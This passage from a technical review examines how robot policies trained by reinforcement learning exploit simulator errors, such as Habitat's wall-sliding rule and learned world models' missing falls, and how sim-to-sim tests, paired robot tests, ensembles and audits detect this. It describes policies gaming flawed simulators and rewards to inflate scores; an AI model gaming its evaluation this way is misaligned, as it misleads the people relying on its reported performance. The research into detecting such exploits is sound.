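Δ(i) is the engine's largest error in predicting the next state, over all states and actions. The constant C depends on the discount factor and on how sharply the return changes between states.

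They then define a mixture in which, at every step, the next state comes from engine i with probability w(i). The theorem states that

G(mixture) ≤ the smallest G(i)

As written, the inequality does not restrict the probabilities, but the proof uses those that bring the mixture closest to reality. With other probabilities, the mixture can be worse than a single engine. If engine A is wrong by 2 mm in every situation and engine B by 10 mm, an equal mixture is wrong by 6 mm on average. Finding the right probabilities would require knowing how far each engine is from reality, and a developer who knew that could also correct the engine.

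The proof also assumes that the best mixture is strictly closer to reality than any single engine, which is most of what the theorem is meant to show. Lei and colleagues justify this with a picture in which the engines are points around reality, so a mixture can lie between them and closer to reality. But mixing engines does not average their predictions. If one engine puts a foot 1 mm too far left and the other puts it 1 mm too far right, an equal mixture puts it in one of those two places at random, so the foot is still always 1 mm from its true position.

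When the real outcome is practically certain, the mixture's distance from reality in any given situation is the weighted average of the engines' distances. The worst error can therefore shrink only if the engines are at their worst in different situations. A hypothetical example illustrates this, with an artifact in the last row that both engines share:

| Situation | Error of engine A | Error of engine B | Average error of an equal mixture |
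|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding contact | 10 mm | 0 mm | 5 mm |
| Impact | 0 mm | 10 mm | 5 mm |
| Pressing against a wall | 6 mm | 6 mm | 6 mm |

Mixing the two engines reduces the worst error from 10 mm to 6 mm. No choice of probabilities can reduce it further, because both engines are wrong by 6 mm when a body presses against a wall. Reinforcement learning could still find a motion that benefits from this error.

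The final step of the proof is also incomplete. To show that the mixture is better, Lei and colleagues need to know that the gaps for single engines actually reach their upper limit, C · Δ(i). They argue that the limit is tight, but a tight limit need not be reached in every problem. An engine may make its worst error in a situation that hardly affects the reward, and its actual gap is then much smaller than the limit. Under its assumption, the argument does support a smaller upper limit for the best mixture, which matches the more cautious statement in the paper's abstract.

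The mixture in the theorem switches engines at every step, but the training system keeps each simulated robot in a single engine. Training therefore works like domain randomization with the engine as an extra random parameter, and the earlier calculation for the peg applies. Honest insertion averages 1. If three engines contribute equally, the peg exploit averages 0.5 when one engine has the artifact, 1 when two have it, and 1.5 when all three do. Mixing engines thus removes the advantage of an exploit that works in only one engine, but has no effect on an exploit that works in all three.

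### Why results change between engines without an exploit

Muratore and colleagues report differences between Vortex and Bullet in both directions, so those tests could not show which engine was closer to reality. They also name different coordinate representations as a cause and add that friction and contact models matter most when a robot handles objects.

Grasps for a pair of robot hands provide a useful comparison, because no reinforcement learning was involved. Shao and Xiao (2024), in *Bimanual Grasp Synthesis for Dexterous Robot Hands*, generated grasps with a search that minimized a formula for instability and overlap. They ran Isaac Gym only afterwards, to test the results, and 54% of the grasps succeeded. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *BiDexGrasp*, later tested the same method in MuJoCo, where only 27% of grasps succeeded on one collection of objects and 30% on another. Abuelsamen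 describes this as a test of identical grasps in two engines, but Lin and colleagues generated new grasps for different objects, and they changed several other conditions as well:

| Condition | Shao and Xiao | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo |
| Size of objects | 20 cm | 30 to 80 cm |
| Density | 2,500 kg/m³ | 2.5 kg/m³ |
| Friction coefficient | 3 | 0.6 |
| Overlap | Grasps with more than 1.5 mm in total failed | 15 mm and 9 mm on the two collections |
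| Success rate | 54% | 27% and 30% |

When Shao and Xiao lowered the friction coefficient from 3 to 0.5 in Isaac Gym, the success rate fell from 54.0% to 45.4%. If friction has a similar effect in MuJoCo, it accounts for about a third of the drop there. The larger objects probably lowered the success rate further, since success in Isaac Gym fell as objects got bigger. The much lower density should have had the opposite effect, because lighter objects were easier to hold. Lin and colleagues also had to add a squeezing motion to the older method, moving each palm by 1 cm and the finger joints by a small angle. The engine may have contributed too, but these results don't show how much.

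The search for grasps never ran Isaac Gym, so it could not have exploited the simulator. The success rate still roughly halved in the second set of tests, so a similar drop for a trained policy does not prove that the policy exploited the simulator.

### What a sim-to-sim test can detect

The earlier equation for the simulated return helps to explain these results. Let R(θ) again be a policy's return in reality, and let S_A(θ) and S_B(θ) be the errors that engines A and B add to it. The difference between the policy's two simulated returns is then

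J_A(θ) − J_B(θ) = S_A(θ) − S_B(θ)

The real return cancels out, so the test compares the two engines with each other, not with reality. A lower return in engine B can mean that errors in A inflated the return there or that an error in B, such as a false contact, reduced it.

Any error that both engines add to the return cancels out as well. Two engines can share an error because they use the same approximation, as MuJoCo and Drake do with their convex contact model, or because they load the same description of the robot and its surroundings. If that description specifies motors that respond instantly, or simplifies a hollow part to a solid block, changing the engine does not correct the mistake.

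Suppose that the peg policy from the earlier example runs in a second engine, alongside two policies that insert the peg honestly. One of these is fragile and works only at the friction it was trained with, while the other is robust. Their returns in the second engine would be:

| Second engine | Exploiting policy | Fragile honest policy | Robust honest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid wall, same friction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
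| Solid wall, different friction | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same artifact, same friction | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Same artifact, different friction | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

If a second engine has a solid wall and different friction, the exploiting policy and the fragile policy both fail there, so developers cannot tell them apart by score alone. If the friction is the same in both engines, only the exploiting policy fails. Developers can rarely match every setting, but they can measure overlap in the original rollouts, where only the exploiting policy's peg passes through the wall.

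The robust policy is a control. If it also failed in the second engine, the likely cause would be a general mismatch, such as weaker motors, rather than anything particular to the exploiting policy. None of the sim-to-sim tests described here both included such a control and measured overlap, so they show that policies depended on their training engines but not that the policies exploited errors in them.

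When the second engine has the same artifact but different friction, the test misclassifies both the fragile policy and the exploiting policy. The fragile policy inserts the peg correctly in the first engine but fails in the second, while the exploiting policy keeps its full return of 1.5.

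## Paired tests in simulation and on a robot

A robot run measures the real return, which cancels out of a sim-to-sim test. When a policy does the same task in simulation and on hardware, its simulated return minus its real return, J(θ) − R(θ), is the simulator's error for that policy. A paired test repeats this comparison for several policies, which also shows whether the error changes their ranking.

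In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) ran a paired test of Habitat, a simulator for robots that navigate buildings. They found that policies were exploiting the way Habitat handled collisions.

### Nine policies in a room and its scanned copy

The robot was given the distance and direction to a point and had to drive there. At each step, the policy received a camera image and the robot's position, and chose to turn 30 degrees left or right, move forward 25 cm, or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

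The team trained nine policies by reinforcement learning in 3D scans of 72 buildings. Three policies used colour images, three used a depth camera, and three used depth estimated from colour images. The test room, which was not among the training scans, measured 6.5 by 10 metres and held cardboard obstacles in three layouts. The team scanned each layout and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Each policy then drove five routes per layout, repeating each route three times in simulation and three times on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. This gave 405 runs in simulation and 405 on the robot.

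To measure agreement, Kadian and colleagues introduced the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC). If sᵢ and rᵢ are the average scores of policy i in simulation and on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It equals 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones and is close to 0 if the simulated scores do not help predict the real ones.

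With the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a contest held entirely in simulation, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies reached the goal almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely.

### A slide that counted as a straight line

One cause was that Habitat let the simulated robot slide along an obstacle after driving into it, a rule common in video games because it makes characters easy to steer. A policy could therefore steer roughly towards the goal in simulation and scrape past obstacles. The real robot had bump sensors and stopped on contact.

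Sliding also improved the score for efficiency. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, had defined this score, called SPL (success weighted by path length), which for a single run is

SPL = success × l / max(p, l)

Here success is 1 or 0, l is the length of the shortest possible route, and p is the length of the route the robot took. Habitat calculated p by adding the straight-line distances between the robot's positions before and after each action, even if a line passed through a wall.

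In a hypothetical example, the shortest route to a goal is 5.00 m long and passes several boxes. At the corner of a box, a policy presses against the side and slides 15 cm along it and 10 cm along the next side, all within one forward action. The robot has moved 25 cm, but the straight line between its two positions cuts through the box and is only 18 cm long. If the policy does this at four corners, Habitat counts 28 cm less than the robot moved:

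| Policy | Distance moved in simulation | Distance counted | Simulated SPL | SPL on a robot that gets stuck on contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps clear of the boxes | 5.50 m | 5.50 m | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Slides round four corners | 5.20 m | 4.92 m | 1 | 0 |

The sliding policy's counted path is 8 cm shorter than the shortest possible route. The formula divides l by the larger of p and l, so the score is capped at 1 and the run looks perfect. Dividing l by p would give 1.02, and a score above 1 would reveal the error. The distance falsely saved at the corners also hides the 20 cm that the policy wasted elsewhere.

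A policy that relies on sliding along walls could be merely fragile rather than exploiting a simulator error, since a real robot without bump sensors might also scrape along a wall. But no real robot can shorten its path by passing through a solid corner.

Training in 72 buildings did not remove the exploit, because all of them used the same collision rule. The buildings differed in layout and appearance, but the physics stayed fixed, as it did in hide-and-seek, so the study does not directly test randomized dynamics.

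A sim-to-sim test could also have missed the problem. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists four other simulators that let agents slide by default: MINOS, DeepMind Lab, AI2-THOR and the first version of Gibson. A policy that relied on sliding in Habitat could have kept its high score in any of them.

### Prediction with sliding disabled

Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that best predicted the robot results. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of actuation noise, which is random error in how far the robot moves or turns. The best combination was no sliding and no noise. The contest had also used no noise, so sliding was the only one of these settings that differed:

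| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The team did not retrain the policies or repeat the robot runs for this comparison. The improvement therefore comes from the simulated tests alone, which is good evidence that sliding had distorted those tests.

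The size of the improvement is less certain. With nine policies, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success correlation is about −0.55 to 0.75 with sliding and 0.41 to 0.97 without it. The team also chose the settings using the same nine policies it used to report the result, so the correlation may be lower for new policies. The correlation also depends on the quality of the scan. It fell by 23% when the team deleted 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces.

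As the theory predicts, sliding distorted the ranking because it helped some policies more than others. Allowing it raised the average SPL in the simulated room by 0 to 0.36, depending on the policy. Some policies trained without sliding also scored higher when the test allowed it, one of them by 0.27, so an artifact can inflate the score of a policy that had no chance to learn to use it.

The contest's organizers responded to this finding in AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), which disabled sliding, stopped giving the robot its exact position, and added noise to its movements and cameras. In the task of driving to a point, the winning team reached the goal in only 28% of runs. Because all these changes came at once, it is unclear from this figure how much sliding had helped earlier entrants.

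### Whether sliding made the policies worse

Policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", according to Kadian and colleagues. Their own robot results are less clear. The average SPL on the real robot was:

| Sensor | Trained with sliding, no noise | Trained without sliding, half noise | Trained without sliding, full noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
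| Depth estimated from colour | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Colour | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

On average, the policies trained with sliding did as well as those trained without sliding at full noise, and better than those trained at half noise. Among the policies that used colour images, the one trained with sliding clearly did best. Each figure comes from 45 runs, so chance alone could shift it by about 0.07, but a shift of that size would not make the policies trained with sliding look much worse than the others.

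The table doesn't show whether training with sliding harmed the policies, because every policy trained with sliding was trained without actuation noise, and every policy trained without sliding had noise. The noise could have biased the comparison in either direction. The simulator predicted the robot's performance best without noise, which the team took as a sign that its noise model might be unrealistic. If so, the noise may have weakened the six policies trained without sliding and hidden any harm from sliding. But full noise gave better results than half noise with every sensor. If noise helps, the policies trained with sliding did well despite lacking it, so sliding may have done little harm. Three more policies, trained with neither sliding nor noise, would have separated the two effects.

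The test room may also have been too easy to expose the problem. The team ran the same policies in simulation in other scanned buildings, which are larger and full of furniture. With sliding disabled, the policies trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.34, against 0.46 for those trained without it. This suggests that relying on sliding hurts performance more where there are more obstacles, although the difference in noise also affects this comparison. The study gives stronger evidence that sliding made simulation a poor predictor of performance on the robot than that it made the policies worse.

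### Agreement between simulation and reality in 2026

Paired tests have since spread from navigation to robot arms, mostly to check whether a simulator can replace some of the robot runs needed to compare policies. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) presents a benchmark of 44 tasks in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab-Arena. To check the benchmark, the company ran one policy, trained only on real data, on eight tasks in simulation and on a robot. Across tasks, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.74 for success and 0.84 for a score that gives credit for partial progress. On the five easier tasks, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.99.

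Unlike the SRCC in Habitat, which measures whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, these figures indicate whether the tasks that are hard for one policy in simulation are also hard for it in reality. The policy had never trained in the simulator, so it could not have learned an exploit there. The simulator was sometimes harder than reality. The policy placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real runs but in none of the simulated ones, where a failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses and leave the policy in a situation it had not learned to handle. Similar success rates can also hide different behaviour. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 80% of simulated runs, but in one of them it needed ten attempts to pick up the spoon, which it picked up on the first try in reality.

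Other tests compared several policies. *DREAM* (2026) ran three policies on simulated reconstructions of real scenes, and *WorldComposer* (2026) ran four types of policy on three tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a learned simulator to reproduce the real-robot ranking of eight policies. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) paired individual runs and checked whether their outcomes matched.

| Source | Comparison | Agreement | Simulated success compared with real |
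|---|---|---|---|
| X Square Robot | One policy across eight tasks | 0.74 for success | Lower in the two tasks described above |
| *WorldComposer* | Four policy types, three tasks | 0.91 | Close to equal |
| *DREAM* | Three policies on each of two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 | Mostly 7 to 14 points lower |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies | 0.989 | Not compared here |
| *SO-101 Bench* | Paired runs of several policies | Same outcome in 56 to 91% of pairs | 9 to 31 points higher |

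A very high correlation means little when there are few policies. If the real and simulated scores of three policies were unrelated, their correlation would still be 0.98 or more about 6% of the time, and simulation would rank the policies correctly one time in six.

Correlation also does not show how much real performance a wrong ranking could lose. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore adds the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. For the nine Habitat policies, the average is about 0.11 in SPL with sliding and 0.04 without. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also checks whether a policy fails under the same conditions in simulation and on the robot,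 such as a change in object layout or instruction wording.

In *SO-101 Bench*, 57 pairs of runs succeeded only in simulation and 10 succeeded only on the robot. These results look most like exploitation of simulator errors, but a wrong parameter explains much of the gap in one group of tasks. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 model put an object in a bin in all nine simulated runs but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and was easily pushed away.

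### Testing policies while they train in the simulator

An exploit is most likely when a policy has trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator that also scores it. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such policies on a real arm at several points during training. The policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They first learned from real and simulated demonstrations, then trained by reinforcement learning in simulation while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations.

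On two tasks, moving an object into a bowl and opening a drawer, success on the real robot generally rose with success in simulation. The team describes the relationship as positive but imperfect and gives no correlation coefficient. Continuing to imitate real demonstrations during training may have helped preserve this relationship, because it penalizes movements that differ from those that worked on the robot.

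Without real data at any stage, the policy succeeded in 6.3% of real attempts to put an object in the bowl, against 81.3% for the full method. Randomizing the textures of the table and background raised success only to 10.9%. Shi and colleagues point to the simulator's limited visual realism. The success rates do not show whether the policy also relied on faulty contacts in the simulator, since either problem would lower them.

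Agreement between simulated and real results, measured on existing policies, can also break down once developers optimize against the simulator. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences from reality can make it hard to improve a simulated score in a way that also improves real performance. It therefore tests policies in many automatically generated scenes, which makes overfitting difficult. This protects against memorizing a scene, but a policy can still exploit a rule common to every scene, as happened across the 72 buildings in Habitat.

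### An omitted effect that a second simulator did not reveal

A paired test can reveal a large simulator error even when the agent does not exploit it. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32 kg six-legged robot in simulation with randomized joint inertia, damping and motor strength. As developers usually do, they left out static friction in the joints, which resists movement even at very low speed.

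The resulting policy performed best of the three the team compared in Webots, a second simulator. On the real robot, it could walk backwards but fell when walking forwards. The team measured the joints and found about nine times as much static friction as in the same joint of a common four-legged robot. Removing the waterproof seals cut this friction by 70%.

When the team added the measured friction to the simulator, the robot stood still during training, so they instead drew the friction at random from a range between zero and 1.2 times the measured value. In Webots the new policy jittered and jumped, but the real robot walked steadily and climbed stairs. A developer who chose between the two policies by their behaviour in Webots would have picked the one that did worse on the robot.

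The first policy was fragile but not an exploit, since it would probably have worked on a robot with looser joints. The team describes how the robot moved but gives no success rates, so the study does not show how reliable the improvement was.

### Finding the cause, and the cost of robot runs

Neither the scores from a paired test nor a single failed run can explain why a simulator poorly predicted a policy's performance. The Habitat team found a likely cause by following the path of a sliding robot, and the static-friction team found one by measuring the joints. Researchers can then change the suspected setting and score the same policies again, as the Habitat team did. If the simulated and real scores agree more closely, the setting was at least part of the reason for the poor prediction. To find out whether it also harmed the policies, researchers have to train new ones with and without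 the artifact, keep everything else the same, and run both groups on the robot.

Robot time limits how often researchers run paired tests. Each real run in the Habitat study took about six minutes, so the 405 runs took 40.5 hours, with a person watching throughout. The simulated tests took less than a minute. Testing the three missing policies, which would have been trained without sliding or noise, would have taken another 13.5 hours on the robot, and training each one would have required 64 graphics processors.

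Scoring each run as a success or failure increases the number of runs needed. Batra and colleagues point out that two nearly identical runs can get very different SPL scores if one robot stops just inside the permitted distance from the goal and the other just outside. Averages over a few runs therefore vary a lot.

For these reasons, the tests cover few policies, from one to nine in the studies that give a number. Even if the correlation between simulated and real performance is close to 1 for the tested policies, further training could still find a simulator error that none of them exploited.

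## Audits of learned simulators

A physics engine's errors come from the equations and shortcuts its programmers chose. A learned simulator replaces the engine with a neural network, whose errors depend largely on the recordings it was trained on. Networks trained on the same recordings can therefore share an error, as randomized instances of one engine do.

### Training a policy on predicted motion

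The recordings contain the robot's state at each moment, the command it received and the state that followed. From these the network learns to predict the next state. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained such a network for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. It reads the last 32 states and commands, which cover about two thirds of a second. Policy training then repeats four steps:

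1. Take starting states from the recordings.
2. Let the policy choose a command, predict the next state, and feed the prediction back into the network as if it were a measurement. Continue for 100 steps, or two seconds.
3. Compute the reward from the predicted states.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning.

The loop needs neither a physics engine nor the robot. But the network was trained to reduce its average error on the recorded transitions, which hardly constrains its predictions for situations that are rare or absent in the recordings. A policy that tries new movements soon reaches such situations. Li and colleagues point out that nothing corrects the errors there without new measurements.

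*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of an exploitable simulator. There must be two policies, A and B, for which

R(A) > R(B) but J(B) > J(A)

where R is the real return and J the simulated one. If the set of possible policies is large enough, the paper proves, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same return. The theorem requires only one pair in the wrong order, however, and swapping two useless policies costs a developer nothing. It does not determine how much real performance training will lose.

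The paper also connects such exploits to reward hacking, the form of specification gaming in which a faulty reward ranks policies wrongly. Whenever a simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, some faulty reward would do the same under true physics. The reverse does not hold when the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the robot's state, because a faulty reward can then mislead training even though a faulty simulator cannot.

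### Ensembles and their shared blind spots

A neural network has no friction coefficient to randomize. Developers instead train an ensemble, several networks that start from different random values, and treat their disagreement as a warning. With M networks f₁, …, f_M and their average prediction μ, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures disagreement in state s under action a as

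u(s, a) = (1/M) · Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Li and colleagues subtract a multiple of the disagreement from the reward:

new reward = r − λ·u

Other methods stop a simulated run when the disagreement gets too large. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this stopping rule to make an existing policy more robust, and without the rule the new policy did worse than the original. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) also stops runs this way, and assumes that the networks are large enough to represent the true motion.

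Disagreement among networks does not reveal an error they all share. In a hypothetical example, five networks are trained only on recordings of steady walking, and the simulated robot then tips so far that a real one would fall. The networks predict body heights of 49, 50, 50, 50 and 51 cm, but the true height is 20 cm. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.6 cm, while their mean error is 30 cm.

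The size of the penalty also matters. Li and colleagues trained policies in one learned simulator with different values of λ. At 0.5 or less, the policies earned high simulated returns by exploiting the network's errors, and outside the simulator they collided with things or failed to walk. At 2 or more, they became too cautious. A value in between worked best, and the team reports a successful test on a real robot. The policies that failed scored higher in simulation, so a developer cannot use simulated return to choose λ.

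### Falls that the simulator did not predict

In November 2026, the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh published an audit of this system, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. Singh rebuilt the network and checked that its outputs and training updates matched those of the released code exactly. Li and colleagues had released one file of recordings from a physics simulator, containing ten episodes of 20 seconds each. The robot trots throughout and never falls. Singh trained on eight of the episodes, which hold about 0.13% as much data as the team reported for the original.

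A second network predicts when a simulated episode ends in a fall, but the recordings it was trained on contained no falls.

Singh trained policies in three rebuilt simulators, each a single network without an ensemble, and tested them in a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot. As a control, Singh ran the original team's own policy in the same model, where it fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. A general mismatch between the MuJoCo model and the recordings therefore does not explain the results for the new policies:

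| Measure | Policies from the three rebuilt simulators | Policy from the released simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated return | 3.79 to 5.13 | 2.07 |
| Episodes with a fall in MuJoCo | 100% | 10% |
| Distance from the training data, relative to the original team's policy | 6.6 to 7.9 times | 1.9 times |

In the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in MuJoCo. Accumulated prediction error was not the only reason for the difference, since the simulators predicted at most 12% of falls even when Singh supplied the true states leading up to them.

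The returns in the table may not be fully comparable, because the released simulator uses an ensemble and reduces the reward when its members disagree, while a single network has no such penalty. The rest of the evidence fits an exploit well. The policies moved far from the recorded motion, collected reward there, and hardly ever encountered a simulated fall. But Singh did not add falls to the recordings while keeping everything else the same, so the audit does not prove that their absence caused the failures. The recordings also covered few walking speeds and directions, and only 12.8% of the velocity commands used in policy training were close to a recorded one.

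Singh rebuilt the simulator as an ensemble of five predictors trained on the same data, then trained two policies with a penalty for disagreement among the predictors. This did not solve the problem, as one policy stood still and the other fell in every episode.

### What the ensemble's disagreement measures

Singh also compared the released ensemble's disagreement with its actual errors. After 100 predicted steps, the rank correlation between them was 0.90, so larger disagreement usually meant a larger error. Part of this correlation arises because both tend to grow with the length of a prediction. The correlation was 0.42 among predictions of the same length, with differences between runs also removed.

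The disagreement underestimated the errors. If it were an accurate standard deviation, about 68% of true outcomes would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 4.6% did. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps. Changing λ can compensate for a constant factor, but no single λ can compensate for one that grows during the run.

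One cause is that each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Singh (2026) notes in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* that earlier research had established that such predictors understate their disagreement. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated after 100 steps, but still far too confident. Another cause is that the released code feeds the average prediction back to all five predictors, which keeps their predictions from drifting apart. When each predictor was fed its own predictions instead, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

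All these figures come from recorded walking, so they do not show whether disagreement also ranks errors correctly in the unfamiliar states that an exploiting policy reaches. In those states, the networks may all be wrong in the same way.

### Better predictions, worse policies

More accurate predictions did not reliably produce policies that walk. Singh briefly trained the released simulator further on data from the MuJoCo model later used to test the policies. All 18 further-trained copies predicted the MuJoCo physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 updates were enough to cause this failure.

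The improvement was limited to short predictions. Only 2 of the 18 copies had a lower error after 100 steps, the length of the runs in policy training. Singh found a similar reversal when comparing two ways of training the network. Networks trained to predict only from recorded states had a 10% lower error after one step than networks trained on their own predictions, but five times the error after 368 steps.

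These failures may not be exploits. In most of the copies, the five predictors disagreed more than in the original, so the same penalty may have reduced the reward for walking too much for the policy to learn it. Singh suggests this explanation but did not test it. Similarly, in a simulator that Singh trained from scratch on 6 million transitions from MuJoCo, the penalty outweighed the reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each simulated episode after one step. For example, if walking earns 1 point per step and the penalty is 1.5 per step, the policy loses 50 points over 100 steps but only half a point if it ends the episode after one.

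Singh trained the simulator on 6 million transitions, which included random motion and runs by policies that often fell. The simulator's failure does not show whether more varied data help, because Singh found mistakes in the scaling of the states and the number of updates during training.

Running a trusted policy inside each simulator predicted how well that simulator's own policies walked better than short-range error did. The test used the original team's policy and measured how well it followed its commands and how much the predictors disagreed while it walked. Each measure ranked the released simulator and its 18 copies in an order that correlated at about 0.8 with their policies' walking ability. However, this check may only measure how far a copy has moved from the simulator it came from, and a team building its first simulator may have no trusted policy.

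The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. It uses simulated recordings and no hardware, and its policies had little training. Even the policies trained in the released simulator fell in roughly a third of episodes in the longer tests. Li and colleagues did get a policy to walk on a real robot, so the audit is evidence of how the method can fail but doesn't establish its failure rate.

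### Dropout as randomization of a learned simulator

In *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) randomized a single network instead of training several. They used dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Dropout is normally on only while the network learns, but they also kept it on while a controller trained inside the learned simulator. Each selection of units, called a mask, makes the network predict slightly different motion, so each mask acts like one randomized version of the simulator in domain randomization. They drew a new mask at every step.

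The tests used two video games, one about driving round a track and one about dodging fireballs. An evolutionary search trained the controllers entirely inside the learned simulators, and the games themselves served as reality. The table gives the average scores in the real games, with a slightly simplified reward for the driving game:

| Simulator used for training | Driving | Dodging |
|---|---|---|
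| One network without dropout | 399 | 849 |
| Average prediction over ten masks | −56 | 798 |
| One mask per run | 601 | 786 |
| New mask at every step | 625 | 933 |
| Two networks, one chosen per run | 398 | Not tested |

In the driving game, the network trained with dropout had a higher error on test data than the one without, so better predictions do not explain the gain. Wellmer and Kwok conclude that variety helped, and suspect that it made the simulator's errors harder to exploit. However, they did not examine the controllers' behaviour for exploits. Each score also comes from one selected controller, so the table does not show how much results vary between training runs.

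The two separate networks learned from the same recordings and brought no improvement. This is only weak evidence that they share the same errors, because the controller also takes the network's internal memory as input, and the two networks encode that memory differently.

Dropout cannot add information that is missing from the training data, because every mask modifies the same network, trained on one set of recordings. It can still weaken an exploit by making the false prediction unreliable, as Jakobi's noise did, but the masks may not disturb the particular prediction that a policy exploits. The games were also a favourable case. The recordings for the dodging game contained many failures because they came from a random player, who survived for an average of about 210 of a possible 2,100 steps.

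### Searching for the errors that a policy would use

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, change what the simulator learns to do. Instead of the smallest average prediction error, they want the simulator for which the worst case over all policies,

max |R(θ) − J(θ)|

is as small as possible. A large error that no policy can use then matters less than a small one that a policy can use repeatedly.

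To find such errors, they train a second policy whose reward is the simulator's prediction error. They prove that the highest return this policy could earn, times a constant, is an upper limit on the worst case above. Their method repeats a loop:

1. Train a critic, a network that learns to tell real transitions from predicted ones.
2. Retrain the simulator to reduce the difference that the critic detects.
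3. Send the error-seeking policy into the real environment, to places where the difference is still large.
4. Add the new transitions to the data.

In one demonstration, an agent has to pass through a narrow gap where a strong wind pushes it down. Randomly collected data hardly covered the gap, and the first simulator predicted the wind badly. The critic located the error, the next rounds collected data there, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

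On five control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the sensitive regions, such as ground contacts and joint limits, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. For a pendulum, the average error over all states rose by more than a third, because the simulator became more accurate in the sensitive regions but less accurate elsewhere. Dann and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside learned simulators for four tasks. Policies trained with their method came close to the best possible return in the real environment, while those trained in a standard simulator, whose data came from a policy seeking ordinary reward, failed in three of the four tasks. Both methods used a million steps in the real environment.

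This method can find an error that is absent from the existing data, because it collects new data where the simulator is wrong. It cannot do this with fixed recordings. The guarantee contains a factor κ, which limits how much more often a policy may visit a situation than that situation appears in the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data, κ is at least 100. If the policy visits a situation that never appears in the data, no finite κ is large enough, and the guarantee does not apply. Dann and colleagues suggest reweighting fixed data but did not test this. *RENEW* (2026) instead proposes using preferences to repair exploited simulators.

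The policy tests used a MuJoCo simulation as the "real" environment. A network that copied MuJoCo perfectly would also copy its force at a distance, so new data remove such an artifact only if they come from real hardware. Collecting such data can be risky because the method deliberately seeks out situations that, as Dann and colleagues note, a stable expert would avoid. For a walking robot, these could include falls, which were missing from the ANYmal recordings.

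## Surveys of practice and the checks available before deployment

Singh audited a learned simulator that another team had released. Any team can run similar checks on its own policy before putting it on a robot, but published work on robot hands contains little evidence that teams do this.

### What developers report

Abuelsamen recorded what the 113 papers in the survey report about their tests:

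| Information | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| A criterion for success | 98 |
| An experiment on a real robot | 89 |
| The number of real trials | 70 |
| The number of unfamiliar objects tested | 40 |
| Anything about the physical plausibility of contact | About 12% of those that Abuelsamen could classify |
| Overlap of hand and object, measured in the physics the policy ran in | None |

Nineteen of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments do not report the number of trials. Among papers that report the number of trials for each task or condition, the most common number is ten.

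These counts are lower limits, because Abuelsamen's notes sometimes omitted a figure that a paper contained. A recheck found 15 trial counts missing from the notes. A similar recheck looked for overlap measurements in 25 of the 85 papers that seemed not to address overlap. It found none, so with 95% confidence at most 8 of the 85 contain one. Tang and colleagues measured overlap in their peg-insertion runs, but they used a gripper, and the survey does not cover grippers.

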